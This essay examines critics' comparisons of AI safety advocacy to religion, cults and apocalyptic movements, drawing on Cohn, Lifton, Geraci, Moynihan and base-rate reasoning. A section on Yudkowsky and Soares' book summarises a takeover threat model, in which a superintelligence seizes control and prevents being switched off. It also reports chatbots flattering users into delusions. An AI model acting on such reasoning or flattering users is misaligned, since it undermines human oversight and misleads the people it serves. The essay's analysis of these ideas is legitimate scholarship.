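# The comparison of AI safety advocacy to a cult or an apocalyptic religion

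## What critics mean by religion, cult and apocalyptic movement

AI safety advocacy is the organised effort to persuade researchers, officials and the public that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe and that people should prevent it. Many advocates are concerned about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Since the 2000s, critics have compared this effort to a religion, a cult and the end-times movements that historians call millenarian. Some study religion and use the comparison to describe the movement. Others use it to argue against taking the warnings seriously, and often call advocates "doomers", a mostly pejorative label for people who think AI is likely to cause human extinction.

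"Religion", "cult" and "apocalyptic" mean different things, and critics aim them at several different groups of people.

### Who the comparison is about

The rationalist movement grew up around a few blogs, chiefly the forum LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky created in 2009. Its members study cognitive bias and probability, hoping to reason better, and Yudkowsky's essays are their common reading. Since the 2000s he has warned that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, could wipe out humanity. The movement is close-knit offline too, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many members share houses.

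Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. An AFP report carried by The Standard in October 2026 traces the idea to the philosopher Peter Singer. He argued in 1972 that someone who ought to ruin their clothes to save a drowning child ought also to make sacrifices for strangers abroad, because distance should not matter. The movement's early organisations worked on charity and poverty. Two financial professionals launched GiveWell in 2007 to analyse how effective charities were, and Giving What We Can followed in 2009, encouraging people to give away at least a tenth of their income. Global catastrophic risk, including risk from AI, is now one of the movement's three main causes, along with poverty and factory farming. Much of the case for it comes from longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. So a person can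 be an effective altruist, give only to malaria charities and have no opinion about AI.

Academic safety researchers study how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Some came to the field through LessWrong or effective altruism. Others, such as Stuart Russell at Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, took up the problem after long careers in mainstream computer science. Safety staff at companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do related work on the products their employers sell, so their incentives differ from those of a professor or a blogger.

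AFP describes rationalism and effective altruism as sharing many members and ideas, and their ties to AI companies are sometimes personal. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says he is not part of effective altruism, but Holden Karnofsky, one of GiveWell's founders, was once his roommate and is now married to his sister Daniela, another founder of Anthropic. Whether Anthropic counts as an effective altruist company depends on whether one goes by people's beliefs or their personal ties.

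In *The Not-So-New Religious Movements* (2014), the sociologist Eileen Barker notes that people often confuse a movement, its leader and its ordinary members, and attribute the traits of one to another. The same confusion applies to AI safety advocacy. Yudkowsky's style of leadership, for example, is not evidence about a doctoral student in Montreal who has never read him.

### Two senses of "religion"

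Scholars do not agree on a definition of religion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Concept of Religion*, people today use the word for a class of social practices whose model cases include Judaism, Christianity, Islam, Hinduism and Buddhism. Harrison's *The Pragmatics of Defining Religion in a Multi-cultural World* sorts most rival definitions into intellectual, affective and functional types. For the argument about AI, the most important contrast is between definitions based on a religion's substance and those based on its function.

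Substantive definitions of religion are based on what people believe in: gods, spirits, a supernatural order. Functional definitions are based on how religion gives people's lives meaning, binds them into a community, marks the year with ritual and keeps up hope in bad times. *On What a Religion Is Not* (2019) finds that ordinary speech leans towards the substantive sense, although empirical research on religions casts doubt on it. One difficulty is that, as Barker notes, requiring a god would exclude much of Buddhism, as well as the Raelians, who call their movement an atheistic religion. Barker therefore prefers a broad account, taken from the theologian Paul Tillich, in which religion offers answers to questions of ultimate concern, such as the purpose of life or what happens at death.

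Worry about AI is not a religion in the substantive sense, because the feared object is a machine that engineers would build and the arguments for fearing it don't appeal to anything supernatural. In the functional sense the comparison fits fairly well, at least for the rationalist community, which has a canon of essays, shared houses and many members who believe that theirs is one of the few communities with a chance of saving humanity. But the functional sense is broad enough to include political parties and environmental campaigns, which also supply purpose and fellowship. A critic can easily show that a group is religious in this sense and leave readers thinking that its members have faith in something supernatural.

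### Cohn's five marks

A millenarian movement expects an imminent, total and collective transformation of this world, usually through a catastrophe. The name comes from the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation. Critics who want a checklist usually go to Norman Cohn (1915–2007), a British historian whose *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957) followed heretical and revolutionary movements in northern and central Europe from the eleventh to the sixteenth century. The encyclopedia article *New Religious Movements* reproduces his definition. Millenarians, for Cohn, expect a salvation with five marks:

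- collective: the faithful enjoy it together, as a body;
- terrestrial: it happens here on earth, and not in a heaven;
- imminent: it will arrive soon, and all at once;
- total: it remakes life completely, and the result is perfect rather than merely better;
- miraculous: supernatural powers bring it about or help to do so.

All five marks describe a salvation. The forecast that AI will kill everyone does not fit the definition on its own, because it includes no salvation. The marks fit better when someone also expects a well-designed superintelligence to abolish disease, scarcity and perhaps death. That hope is collective, earthly and total, and it is also imminent for people who expect such a machine within a few years.

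The hope for a perfect AI future does not meet the fifth mark as Cohn wrote it, but later scholars loosened the mark. *New Religious Movements* replaces "supernatural" with "superhuman", because believers in UFOs expect rescue by extraterrestrials who obey natural law. It also drops the requirement that salvation be earthly, because Heaven's Gate, whose members killed themselves together in California in 1997, never expected salvation on earth. A superintelligent machine could plausibly count as a superhuman agency, so whether this hope counts as millenarian depends on whether the critic uses Cohn's definition or the revised one.

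The revised scheme also includes avertive apocalypticism, which fits AI safety advocacy better than Cohn's original category does. In this form, a prophet predicts imminent destruction but says people can still prevent it by changing their conduct. Elizabeth Clare Prophet of the Church Universal and Triumphant taught in the late 1980s and early 1990s that her followers could hold off nuclear war through spoken "decrees" that called on protective spiritual masters. AI safety advocacy likewise warns of a danger, says there is little time, and proposes a remedy. Its remedies differ in kind, however, because outsiders can check whether a safety test or a treaty could affect the danger, and they can hardly do that for a decree.

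"Apocalyptic" is an even looser term. CenSAMM's *Apocalypticism* (2021), an entry from a British research centre on such movements, offers a working definition that includes belief in the impending or merely possible destruction of the world, whether religious or secular. By that standard, anyone who thought in 1962 that nuclear war might happen held an apocalyptic belief. Most AI safety advocates hold one too, but very little can be inferred from that.

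CenSAMM's *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism* (2021) also observes that liberal political writing has used millenarian language to discredit rivals on the left and right as fanatics. Cohn diagnosed a "paranoiac delusion" both in the crowds around medieval prophets and in the followers of Hitler and Lenin. *Norman Cohn*, an entry in the Critical Dictionary of Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements, reports that critics objected to his psychoanalytic speculation and that he eventually concluded the psychoanalytic approach could not explain social phenomena. One can use Cohn's five marks without his diagnosis. Critics of AI safety advocacy who apply the marks often want to make the diagnosis too, but they need separate evidence for it.

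### "Cult", and Lifton's eight criteria

In common use, a cult is a group that controls its members through a leader, isolation and pressure. Sociologists once used the word as a neutral technical term, alongside "church", "sect" and "denomination". Since the 1970s, scholars of religion have tended to say "new religious movement" instead because, Barker explains, the popular word already implies brainwashing, fraud, sexual abuse and possibly mass suicide. A researcher trying to find out whether a group does these things cannot start by defining it as one that does. Inform, a British charity that collects information on minority religions, had more than 4,500 organisations on file when Barker wrote, but the public hears about only a handful, mostly after a disaster. LSE's *The C Word* (2024) calls the term unfit for purpose at best and destructive at worst.

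Researchers in the rival field of cultic studies keep the word "cult" because they regard abuse as the defining feature of the groups they study, and because a neutral label can make a dangerous group sound like just another minority faith. San Diego State University's *Cult, New Religious Movement, or Minority Religion?* proposes a compromise term, "cult-like behavior", which fraternities, megachurches and sales teams can show as well as religions. Another such term is "high-control group", which means a group that regulates its members' information, relationships, time and doubts, whatever they believe.

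The best-known tool for judging such behaviour comes from the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton. In the 1950s he interviewed people who had gone through "thought reform" at the hands of Chinese communists, among them 15 Chinese who had fled after indoctrination in universities. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961) he drew from this material eight themes by which, he proposed, one could judge any environment:

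- milieu control: the group controls what members hear, say and eventually think;
- mystical manipulation: leaders stage experiences that seem spontaneous and appear to confirm a higher purpose;
- demand for purity: members must divide the world into good and evil and strive for perfection;
- cult of confession: members must disclose their faults, which the group then uses against them;
- sacred science: the doctrine is beyond question and claims scientific authority;
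- loading the language: jargon and clichés close down thought;
- doctrine over person: when experience contradicts the doctrine, the member must deny the experience;
- dispensing of existence: the group decides who has a right to exist, usually in a figurative sense, and writes off outsiders and leavers.

Almost everything on the list concerns a group's conduct. A group that expects the end of the world may still let its members argue, travel and leave as they please, while one that teaches salesmanship may control them closely. The criteria are also matters of degree. *Recovery from Abusive Groups* paraphrases Lifton's caution that no environment ever achieves complete totalism and that many fairly moderate ones show some signs of it. In-house jargon among rationalists is therefore weak evidence of a cult, because surgeons and sailors have jargon too. It would be strong evidence about a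 particular group if that group cut members off from their families or punished doubt.

The source of such evidence also matters. Barker points out that members tend to keep quiet about embarrassing secrets, while organised opponents select the bad and ignore anything ordinary.

### Three claims that critics run together

When someone calls AI safety advocacy a religion or a cult, they may be making any of three claims.

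- The movement resembles a religion.
- Its members believe what they believe for religious or social reasons.
- Its beliefs are therefore false, or at least unjustified.

Each of these claims needs its own support. Critics can test a claim of resemblance by comparing the group with Cohn's marks or Lifton's criteria and counting the matches. A claim about why members believe needs evidence about causes, such as whether they knew the arguments before they made friends in the group, or whether they change their minds when the facts change. A judgment about the beliefs themselves needs either evidence about AI or a reason why the causes of a belief should discredit it.

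A religious sect can be right about a coming disaster even if most of its members believe in it for religious and social reasons. For example, a preacher might tell a devout sect living below a dam that God will drown their valley for its sins. Nearly all his followers would believe him because they trust him and because their families do, but one of them inspects the dam and has told him about a widening crack. A neighbour who stayed because the people warning him were fanatics would drown, since the dam really was failing.

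He commits the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim true or false by where it came from. The neighbour cannot learn the state of the concrete from the origin of the warning.

The origin of a belief can still affect whether someone is justified in holding it. A debunking argument uses a causal premise, that people hold a belief because of a certain process, and an epistemic premise, that the process would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. If both premises are true and the believers have no independent evidence, their belief is unjustified. This arguably applies to most of the sect's members, but not to the inspector, who would not have seen a crack if the dam were sound.

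How much a group's belief in a danger should change an outsider's mind depends on how many times more likely the group would be to hold that belief if the danger were real than if it were not. If a sect would predict a flood either way, its prediction should leave an outsider's estimate of the probability of a flood unchanged. A successful debunking argument therefore removes a reason to believe the warning but gives no reason to think it false.

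Debunking a belief by pointing to how people came to hold it is legitimate for some purposes in the AI debate. If a thousand people in one social circle all expect catastrophe because they defer to the same few writers, an outsider should not count their views as a thousand independent judgements. People are also understandably tempted to argue this way. Researchers can test how present AI systems behave, but nobody can inspect a superintelligence before it exists, so people fall back on judging those who warn about it.

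However, an account of what caused Berkeley rationalists to believe AI is dangerous does not apply to a computer scientist who reached the same conclusion in a different way. People who dismiss the danger also have friends, careers and sometimes shares in AI companies, which could explain their belief just as well.

### A short timeline of the comparison

- 2008: Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argues in the article *Apocalyptic AI* that popular writing on robotics and AI carries on Jewish and Christian apocalyptic hopes.
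- 2016: the web developer Maciej Cegłowski calls belief in superintelligence a form of religion in a widely read talk.
- 2023: the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen writes that concern about AI risk has turned into a cult.
- 2024: Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres publish their paper on TESCREAL, an acronym for seven movements and ideas, rationalism and effective altruism among them.
- 2025: newspapers apply the word "cult" to the Zizians, a rationalist splinter group whose suspected part in four murders made it notorious.
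- 2026: critics in American politics turn the charge on effective altruism and Anthropic.

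## Scholars of religion on artificial intelligence as apocalypse

Scholars of religion first applied the comparison to people who looked forward to superintelligent machines. Robert Geraci (2008) argued in *Apocalyptic AI* that popular science books about robotics and AI had merged apocalyptic religion with scientific research. Later writers applied his reading to people who fear AI, but it fits them less well.

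### Geraci on Moravec and Kurzweil

Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, compares ancient Jewish and Christian texts with modern ones. The ancient texts are 2 Baruch, 4 Ezra, 1 Enoch, the letters of Paul and the Book of Revelation. The modern texts are mainly four works of popular science: *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999) by Hans Moravec, a pioneer of mobile robots at Carnegie Mellon University, and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The singularity is the moment when machine intelligence very rapidly overtakes human intelligence.

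Geraci found three features in both the ancient apocalyptic writers and Moravec and Kurzweil: alienation from the present world, hope for a new one, and new bodies to live in it. The ancient writers felt alienated because evil powers made good people suffer, while Moravec and Kurzweil object to the limits of the human body, since people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades. The ancient writers expected God to defeat evil soon and set up a kingdom free of it, while Moravec and Kurzweil expect intelligent machines to spread through the cosmos and turn it into an enormous thinking computer.

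In the ancient texts, human beings are too tainted by sin to enter the kingdom as they are, so they receive glorified, angelic bodies. In the modern ones, they "upload" their minds by copying the pattern of a brain into a machine, where it could run forever. Moravec and Kurzweil add that, with enough computing power, the uploaded minds could bring back the dead as simulations. As a counterpart to God's plan, Moravec relies on evolution to bring about the new world, and Kurzweil on a "Law of Accelerating Returns", by which orderly systems such as technology grow exponentially.

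Neither man was a safety advocate. They promised paradise, and Moravec thought the dangers would largely resolve themselves, because antisocial software would sell poorly and manufacturers would soon stop making it. Much of AI safety research exists because its practitioners doubt that. Some of the writers Geraci studied also called the shift from biological to machine life morally good, whereas most safety advocates would regard machines replacing humanity as the disaster they are trying to prevent.

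Some safety advocates make Geraci's comparison themselves. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who helped organise a 2023 open letter asking AI companies to pause, told the Associated Press (2025) that the scientific case for ideas like Kurzweil's is no stronger than the case for a religious afterlife. In the same report, Kurzweil conceded that AI is his religion.

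In his early work, Geraci took no position on whether the predictions were true. He thought they mattered "whether or not they are plausible", because they shape how the public and governments think about robots, and he wanted people to debate their religious content openly. He had some evidence of their reach. Of the robotics enthusiasts he surveyed, 30 per cent had read at least one of these books, and Congress had invited Kurzweil to speak in support of a bill on nanotechnology.

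In *Engineering Prophecies* (2018), Geraci goes further. He writes that the parallels with religious prophecy "call into question the likelihood" of transcendent machines, since no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. (The next section discusses whether AI predictions have failed in the same way.) He then concedes that Moravec and Kurzweil rely on measured trends in computing, which is at least more promising than relying on a vision. His other objections do not depend on the comparison with religion: exponential growth cannot continue for long, resources are limited, and there is a huge gap between a program that suggests replies to emails and a godlike mind. The email example is now dated, since he was writing before ChatGPT.

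Geraci also argues that these hopes result from the Jewish and Christian apocalyptic beliefs that pervade Western culture. His best evidence is a contrast with Japan, where Buddhist and Shinto traditions allow many kinds of objects to be sacred and a different story about robots became common. In the early days of industrial robotics, Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when a factory introduced robots. The contrast is suggestive, but Japan and the United States differ in many other ways, and people with no Christian background have also wanted to live forever. Syed Mustafa Ali has criticised Geraci for leaving out the history of race and colonialism. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, call that criticism powerful.

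### From hope to fear

Geraci and Robinson also note that many people had come to think about AI in terms of possible human extinction. A decade earlier, James Hughes had discussed hope and fear together in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* (2008). Hughes headed the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which Geraci counts as transhumanist, meaning that it wants technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds. Hughes argues that the millennial impulse does not need the supernatural, and gives revolutionary socialism and fascism as examples.

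In an abstract for the 2008 Global Catastrophic Risks Conference in Oxford, Hughes named four biases that come with the impulse: over-optimism, over-pessimism, fatalism and messianism. A fatalist about AI might think nobody can change the outcome, and a messianist might wait for one brilliant person, or one well-behaved machine, to save everybody. The biases can lead people to underestimate a danger as well as exaggerate it. Hughes hoped knowing about them would help people separate grounded assessments of risk from what he called "psycho-cultural baggage". He treated a warning's resemblance to prophecy as a reason to check it more carefully.

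His chapter appeared in a volume that the philosopher Nick Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. Bostrom later wrote *Superintelligence*, one of the best-known books on the danger of AI. So people who study catastrophic risk were publishing warnings about millennial thinking in their own field by 2008, well before most of the current debate.

The anthropologist Beth Singler attended a transhumanist conference in Britain, where speakers hoped that technology would end suffering and death. She also followed discussions on LessWrong, the rationalists' forum, as an example of what she calls existential despair. According to Geraci and Robinson's summary, she argues that anxiety underlies both the hope and the despair. That seems a plausible account of mood, but the conference drew only about sixty people, and people sometimes have good reason to be anxious.

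*Prophetic memory* (Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh, 2026) compares people who talk about AI in public with the prophets of the Hebrew Bible. It discusses Yudkowsky, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google and began warning about AI in 2023. Lagerkvist and colleagues point out that a biblical prophet's warning also gave hope, because it could mean that people still had a chance to avert the disaster. Safety advocates offer the same kind of hope. One important difference the scholars note is that the AI prophets, unlike the biblical ones, do not claim to speak for a god.

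Some of their evidence is much weaker. They link Altman's remark that "we'll see in the coming years" a serious challenge to Google's search engine to prophetic "seeing". They admit that such phrases are common but say that the speaker is what matters. Harari has denied being a prophet, and they answer that Amos denied it too. If talking about the future and denying that one is a prophet both count as signs of being one, it is hard to see what a public expert on AI could say that would count against their reading.

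In *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Ruby Thelot lists six stages that most millenarian stories share: a soiled world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue by some higher power and a utopia. In the AI version, human bodies are imperfect, technologists promise to free people from them, workers lose their jobs, a misaligned superintelligence threatens to kill everyone, a few researchers solve the problem in time, and an age of abundance follows. Thelot argues that because the stories match, warnings about AI should count for less when governments make policy, and are mainly worth studying as a sign of old, repressed fears.

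Thelot partly creates the match by joining ideas from different people into one story. The hope of escaping the body comes from Moravec and Kurzweil, and the fear of a misaligned machine comes from people like Yudkowsky and Bostrom. In the combined story, the cataclysm is "necessary for the arrival of paradise", whereas for Yudkowsky it would permanently rule out paradise.

Even if the match were perfect, the conclusion about policy would not follow, just as the sect's religion did not make the dam safe. Thelot's example of a secular rescue is a team of scientists who divert an asteroid at the last second, and asteroids do hit the Earth. Climate change is also a real danger, and Mascareño (2024), in *Contemporary visions of the next apocalypse*, finds a single apocalyptic script behind responses to it and to AI, in which people portray a catastrophe as inevitable and yet avoidable if everyone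 acts now. Because people apply this script to well-established dangers as well as doubtful ones, it does not help to distinguish them.

Thelot is more persuasive in asking who would be saved. Uploading one's mind or leaving the planet would probably be open only to people who could pay, and today's facial recognition systems already misidentify black and brown faces. This criticism applies mostly to the optimists. Contributors to The Immanent Frame, an online forum on religion and secularism, make a related complaint about the safety debate, arguing that the image of a coming robot god draws attention away from the growing power of companies. They may be right, but showing this would take evidence about where public attention goes, and the danger could be real either way.

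Geraci told AP in 2025 that the language has hardly changed since he began studying it, but that its spread surprises him: "What was once very weird is kind of everywhere." He attributed the spread partly to money, since Altman now has a financial incentive to say that human-level AI is imminent. He also said that human beings are "deeply, profoundly, inherently religious", so people in Silicon Valley who have given up ordinary religion may look to AI for transcendence.

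The financial explanation fits executives with something to sell, but it fits Hinton poorly because he gave up his job at Google before he began to warn the public. If everyone is inherently religious, including people who think AI is harmless, then religiousness cannot explain why only some secular people fear AI.

### Moynihan's distinction between apocalypse and extinction

Thomas Moynihan, who has written a history of the idea of human extinction, is a visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he is hardly neutral. In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* (2024), he begins by conceding much to the critics. Late medieval theologians such as William of Ockham worried about an all-powerful God whom no rule could bind, and they distinguished between what God could do and what he chooses to do. Moynihan sees the same worry in the contrast between "unaligned"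 and "aligned" superintelligence.

Moynihan finds old versions of both sides in today's quarrel over AI. In the fourth century, Gregory of Nyssa warned against reaching perfection too quickly. The medieval Brethren of the Free Spirit tried to become godlike by throwing off all moral restraint, and Moynihan compares them to the people who want to build AI as fast as possible.

He then asks whether a religious ancestry discredits an idea, and turns to a dispute between two German philosophers. Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that the modern belief in progress is Christian eschatology in disguise, and is therefore illegitimate. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that Christianity had taught Europeans to expect answers to questions such as where history is going, and that when the promised end failed to arrive, people turned to the idea of progress for answers. On this account, belief in progress can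 be sensible, though people will be tempted to extend it too far.

He replies mainly by distinguishing apocalypse from extinction. An apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, whereas extinction ends it. In the Book of Revelation, for example, God judges the dead, the wicked get what they deserve, and the suffering of the faithful turns out to have had a purpose. On this view, history has a meaning, and God planned how it would end. If a machine killed everyone tomorrow, the universe would continue, but no human being would be left to whom anything mattered.

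The distinction is clear for someone who fears that AI will kill everyone and just wants ordinary human life to continue. But many people who worry about AI also hope for the utopia that a safe superintelligence might bring, and some expect it to fill the galaxies with happy minds. Moynihan admits that the hope for a final, perfect answer to all our problems resembles the Christian millennium.

A choice between extinction and utopia differs from the apocalypse in Revelation, where the destruction of the wicked and the reward of the faithful are both certain parts of one plan. With AI, only one of the two outcomes can happen, and nothing guarantees that it will be the good one. Extinction would also kill both the people who warned of it and those who laughed at them, so believers could not look forward to being proved right.

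The view that the whole future of the universe depends on what a few thousand people do in the next ten years resembles religion in giving those people's lives a cosmic meaning. Moynihan worries that such high stakes could push people into rash decisions in pursuit of a perfect outcome. His distinction is therefore a fairly good defense of the fear of extinction but a rather poor one of the hope of utopia. He concludes that the similarities to theology are a reason for vigilance but not evidence that AI is safe.

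### Cohn's marks and "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

The religious comparison should be strongest for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that a superintelligence, an AI smarter than humanity collectively, would kill everyone.

In a Vox review, *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, Sigal Samuel explains that their reasoning starts from how companies make AI. Engineers who design a television understand its parts and how they work together, but a language model is closer to something people grow. A company trains it on huge amounts of text until it learns to predict the next word, and nobody understands exactly how the resulting mass of numbers solves problems. That makes bad behaviour hard to prevent. For example, some chatbots have flattered users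 into delusions, although nobody trained them to, and kept flattering people after the companies tried to fix it.

The argument that leads from a flattering chatbot to the death of everyone also depends on instrumental convergence, an idea Yudkowsky has long defended. It holds that a powerful system will achieve any goal better if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. A superintelligence with a goal its makers never intended would therefore have a reason to take control from humans, and by definition it would be better at planning than they are. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people must stop all efforts to build such a machine, by bombing data centres if necessary. Yudkowsky has put the odds of everyone dying at 99.5 per cent, and Soares told Samuel that his figure was above 95 per cent.

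By contrast, the International AI Safety Report 2026 is a review of research on general-purpose AI, written by a large international group of experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio. It covers criminal misuse, malfunctions and effects on society such as lost jobs, and it treats the loss of human control as a possibility about which experts disagree.

Cohn's marks, taken strictly, do not apply to a forecast of extinction, so the table applies them more loosely and records whether each document predicts the kind of change they describe, good or bad.

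| Cohn's mark | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | International AI Safety Report 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Collective | Fits the disaster, which kills everyone. No body of the faithful survives it. | Mostly fails. Many of the harms fall on particular people, such as victims of fraud. |
| Terrestrial | Fits. People die here, because of a machine that other people built. | Fits, as it would for a report on influenza. |
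| Imminent | Partly fits. Yudkowsky expects it soon, but only if someone builds the machine. | Mostly fails. Some harms have already arrived, and experts disagree about the worst ones. |
| Total | Fits the disaster, but nothing perfect comes of it. | Fails. It deals with risks that people can manage in a world that carries on. |
| Miraculous | Fails on Cohn's wording. Arguable if a superhuman power is enough. | Fails. |

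On imminence, Lagerkvist and colleagues quote a 2024 interview in which Yudkowsky guessed that the time remaining was closer to five years than to fifty. His book fits three of the marks under the looser question, and all five on a generous reading. A large asteroid heading for Earth would fit four, all but the miraculous one, so a high score is little reason to doubt a warning. The report also warns about AI, but it fits only one mark, in a way that hardly matters. Critics who call AI safety advocacy apocalyptic are usually thinking of something like Yudkowsky's book.

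Yudkowsky has hopes for superintelligence as well as fears. He at first wanted to speed up its creation, and he still thinks that people could in principle align one with human values. He told Samuel that it is humanity's only chance of ever colonising the galaxies. This hope is collective, and similar in scale to Kurzweil's. But Yudkowsky does not expect it to come true soon, and he campaigns to stop people from building the machine that would fulfil it. In this he is closer to Gregory of Nyssa than to most millenarian prophets, who wanted the kingdom to come as quickly as possible.

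Hughes's list of biases may be more useful here than Cohn's marks. Putting the odds at 99.5 per cent is extraordinarily confident for an event without precedent, so it is fair to suspect over-pessimism. The charge of fatalism doesn't fit, because the book is a plea for people to act.

Samuel makes a different criticism, that the book's case is a worldview, by which she means a set of assumptions, evidence, methods of prediction and values that lock together into one story. A faulty part is hard to notice from outside, so the whole can look more plausible than it is. She considers the opposite case a worldview too, that AI is a normal technology like electricity, to which society can adapt with research and regulation. She reached this conclusion because she found many of the book's arguments "alarmingly compelling", then found the opposite case compelling as well, and could not hold both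 in mind and weigh them. She compares the experience to the drawing that looks like a duck one moment and a rabbit the next.

This describes well what reading the two sides is like, and it may explain why the argument so often becomes one about religion. Her headline is unfair to the book, though. Yudkowsky and Soares do make an argument, which she summarises well, and by her own account their opponents have a worldview too. She advises taking each story apart and examining the pieces. Researchers can already do that for the claims that companies do not understand their own models and that training leaves behind behaviour nobody wanted, but not yet for the claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone, which Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody could examine until it was too late.

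## The argument from failed prophecies

Critics often judge warnings about AI by the record of people who gave similar warnings. Pessimists Archive (2023), a newsletter about past technology scares, compared Yudkowsky with Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist who argued in *The Population Bomb* that population growth would doom humanity. More than fifty years ago, Ehrlich wrongly predicted that the end would come "sometime in the next 15 years".

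The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many groups have announced that the world would soon end or change completely.
2. All of them were wrong.
3. The warning about AI belongs with theirs.
4. It therefore deserves little credence.

Many groups have predicted the end of the world, and all of them were wrong. Their record is less informative than it sounds, because if a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be left to record it. Anyone who looks back will therefore find that every such prediction failed, however dangerous the past really was. Predictions of smaller disasters, or of God's kingdom on earth, are a fairer test because people would survive to see them come true, and the religious predictions of this kind have done very badly.

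The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made a version of the argument in a 2016 talk on superintelligence. He distinguished an inside view, which weighs a group's arguments on their merits, from an outside view, which considers what kind of group is making them. He imagined people in robes and beads who live in a remote compound and have an argument that a listener can't fault. The listener would still suspect a cult, and Cegłowski thought that suspicion deserved some weight. He saw a similarity in believers in superintelligence, who also hoped for eternal life and thought the fate of the world depended on a small circle of clever people. He also objected to their arguments on the merits, saying for example that Einstein's intelligence would have been little help in getting an unwilling cat into a carrier.

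Taking the outside view is sensible for someone who can't judge the arguments. Most people have heard persuasive arguments for false conclusions, and they are right to hesitate before quitting their jobs over a new argument. But someone who always ignored the content of arguments could not learn about a new danger until it arrived.

### How much a resemblance should count

An example with made-up numbers shows how much evidence a religious-looking trait provides. Suppose that 1 per cent of movements that warn of catastrophe are right, and that 80 per cent of the wrong movements and 60 per cent of the right ones have a revered founder. The 60 per cent figure is high because movements that warn of real dangers also tend to have revered founders, jargon and talk of the end.

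Out of 10,000 such movements, 100 are right, and 60 of those have a revered founder. Of the 9,900 that are wrong, 7,920 have one. So 60 of the 7,980 movements with revered founders are right, or about 0.75 per cent. Someone who learns that a movement has a revered founder should lower their estimate of the chance that it is right from 1 per cent to about 0.75 per cent.

The general rule is to multiply the odds by 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. The table applies this rule to people who start from different estimates. The last column assumes they learn of five such traits, each independent of the others.

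| Starting estimate | After one trait | After five independent traits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.75% | 0.24% |
| 20% | 15.8% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 42.9% | 19.2% |

After learning about the founder, two people who started at 1 per cent and 50 per cent still disagree almost as much as before. Their conclusions depend almost entirely on their starting estimates, which statisticians call priors. Learning about five traits would change the estimates more, but real traits are rarely independent. A group with a revered founder is also more likely to have its own jargon and shared houses, so a critic who counts all three is partly counting the same evidence three times.

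A trait would be strong evidence against a movement's claims if false movements usually had it and true ones rarely did. If about 80 per cent of false movements and only 8 per cent of true ones had it, a starting estimate of 20 per cent that the claims are true would fall to about 2.4 per cent. Refusing to admit failed predictions might be such a trait, but nobody has measured how common any of these traits are.

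### Which earlier warnings belong with AI

The prior depends on the reference class, which is the group of earlier warnings one compares with the warning about AI. People who disagree about AI usually also disagree about which reference class to use.

#### Sects

Effective altruists have debated a fairly narrow reference class: claims that a godlike being may soon arrive, that people who prepare properly will enjoy heaven on earth, and that everyone will perish if they don't. If warnings about AI belong in this class, their prior probability should be tiny. But the class leaves out how people reached their conclusion. Unlike prophets, who rely on scripture or visions, people who worry about AI rely on claims about how companies train machines, and engineers can check at least some of those claims.

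Those who reject the comparison cite warnings that seemed far-fetched but proved correct. A physicist who warned in 1942 that atomic weapons were coming would have sounded like a crank to most people, and so would a doctor who called for a province to lock down in January 2020. In 1519 an Aztec official might sensibly have ignored priests who linked the strangers on the coast to a prophecy, yet within a few years the Spaniards had destroyed his empire. The Aztec case resembles what safety advocates fear because a small group with better technology overwhelmed a large society, although the Spaniards also had thousands of local allies and brought smallpox. All these examples are hand-picked, however, and people forget the doctors who raised the alarm over diseases that never spread widely.

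#### Technological scares

*The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an April 2026 essay in Palladium, compares AI with nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming. It observes that civilisation is still here and that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply."

The essay rejects the comparison with millenarian sects because those sects expected Christ to bring a permanent utopia, not technology to destroy society. It also finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse in the Industrial Revolution. In the later nineteenth century, some intellectuals worried that industrial civilisation would end when the coal ran out, but the public hardly noticed. Such fears became popular only after the First World War, when nearly every Western pundit began to worry that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. If that history is right, fear of a technological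 apocalypse is about a century old and began with an actual catastrophe.

The interwar fear of modern war is a poor example of a false alarm. Civilisation survived, but the next war killed tens of millions of people. Palladium gives some credit to those who foresaw the bombing of cities, although they overestimated how much it would achieve. The fear also helped persuade governments to found the League of Nations and to limit their navies by treaty.

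Other items on the list have turned out differently. Ehrlich's deadline passed, the planet is warming roughly as climate scientists said it would, and nuclear war could still happen. Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, a Romanian summary of a *New York Times* essay, groups alarm about climate, Covid and AI into one apocalyptic style, though Covid killed millions of people. Using technological scares as the reference class therefore supports a higher prior than using sects, at least for serious harm short of extinction. Palladium itself says that the reasoning behind each prediction "should be evaluated apart from the broader trend".

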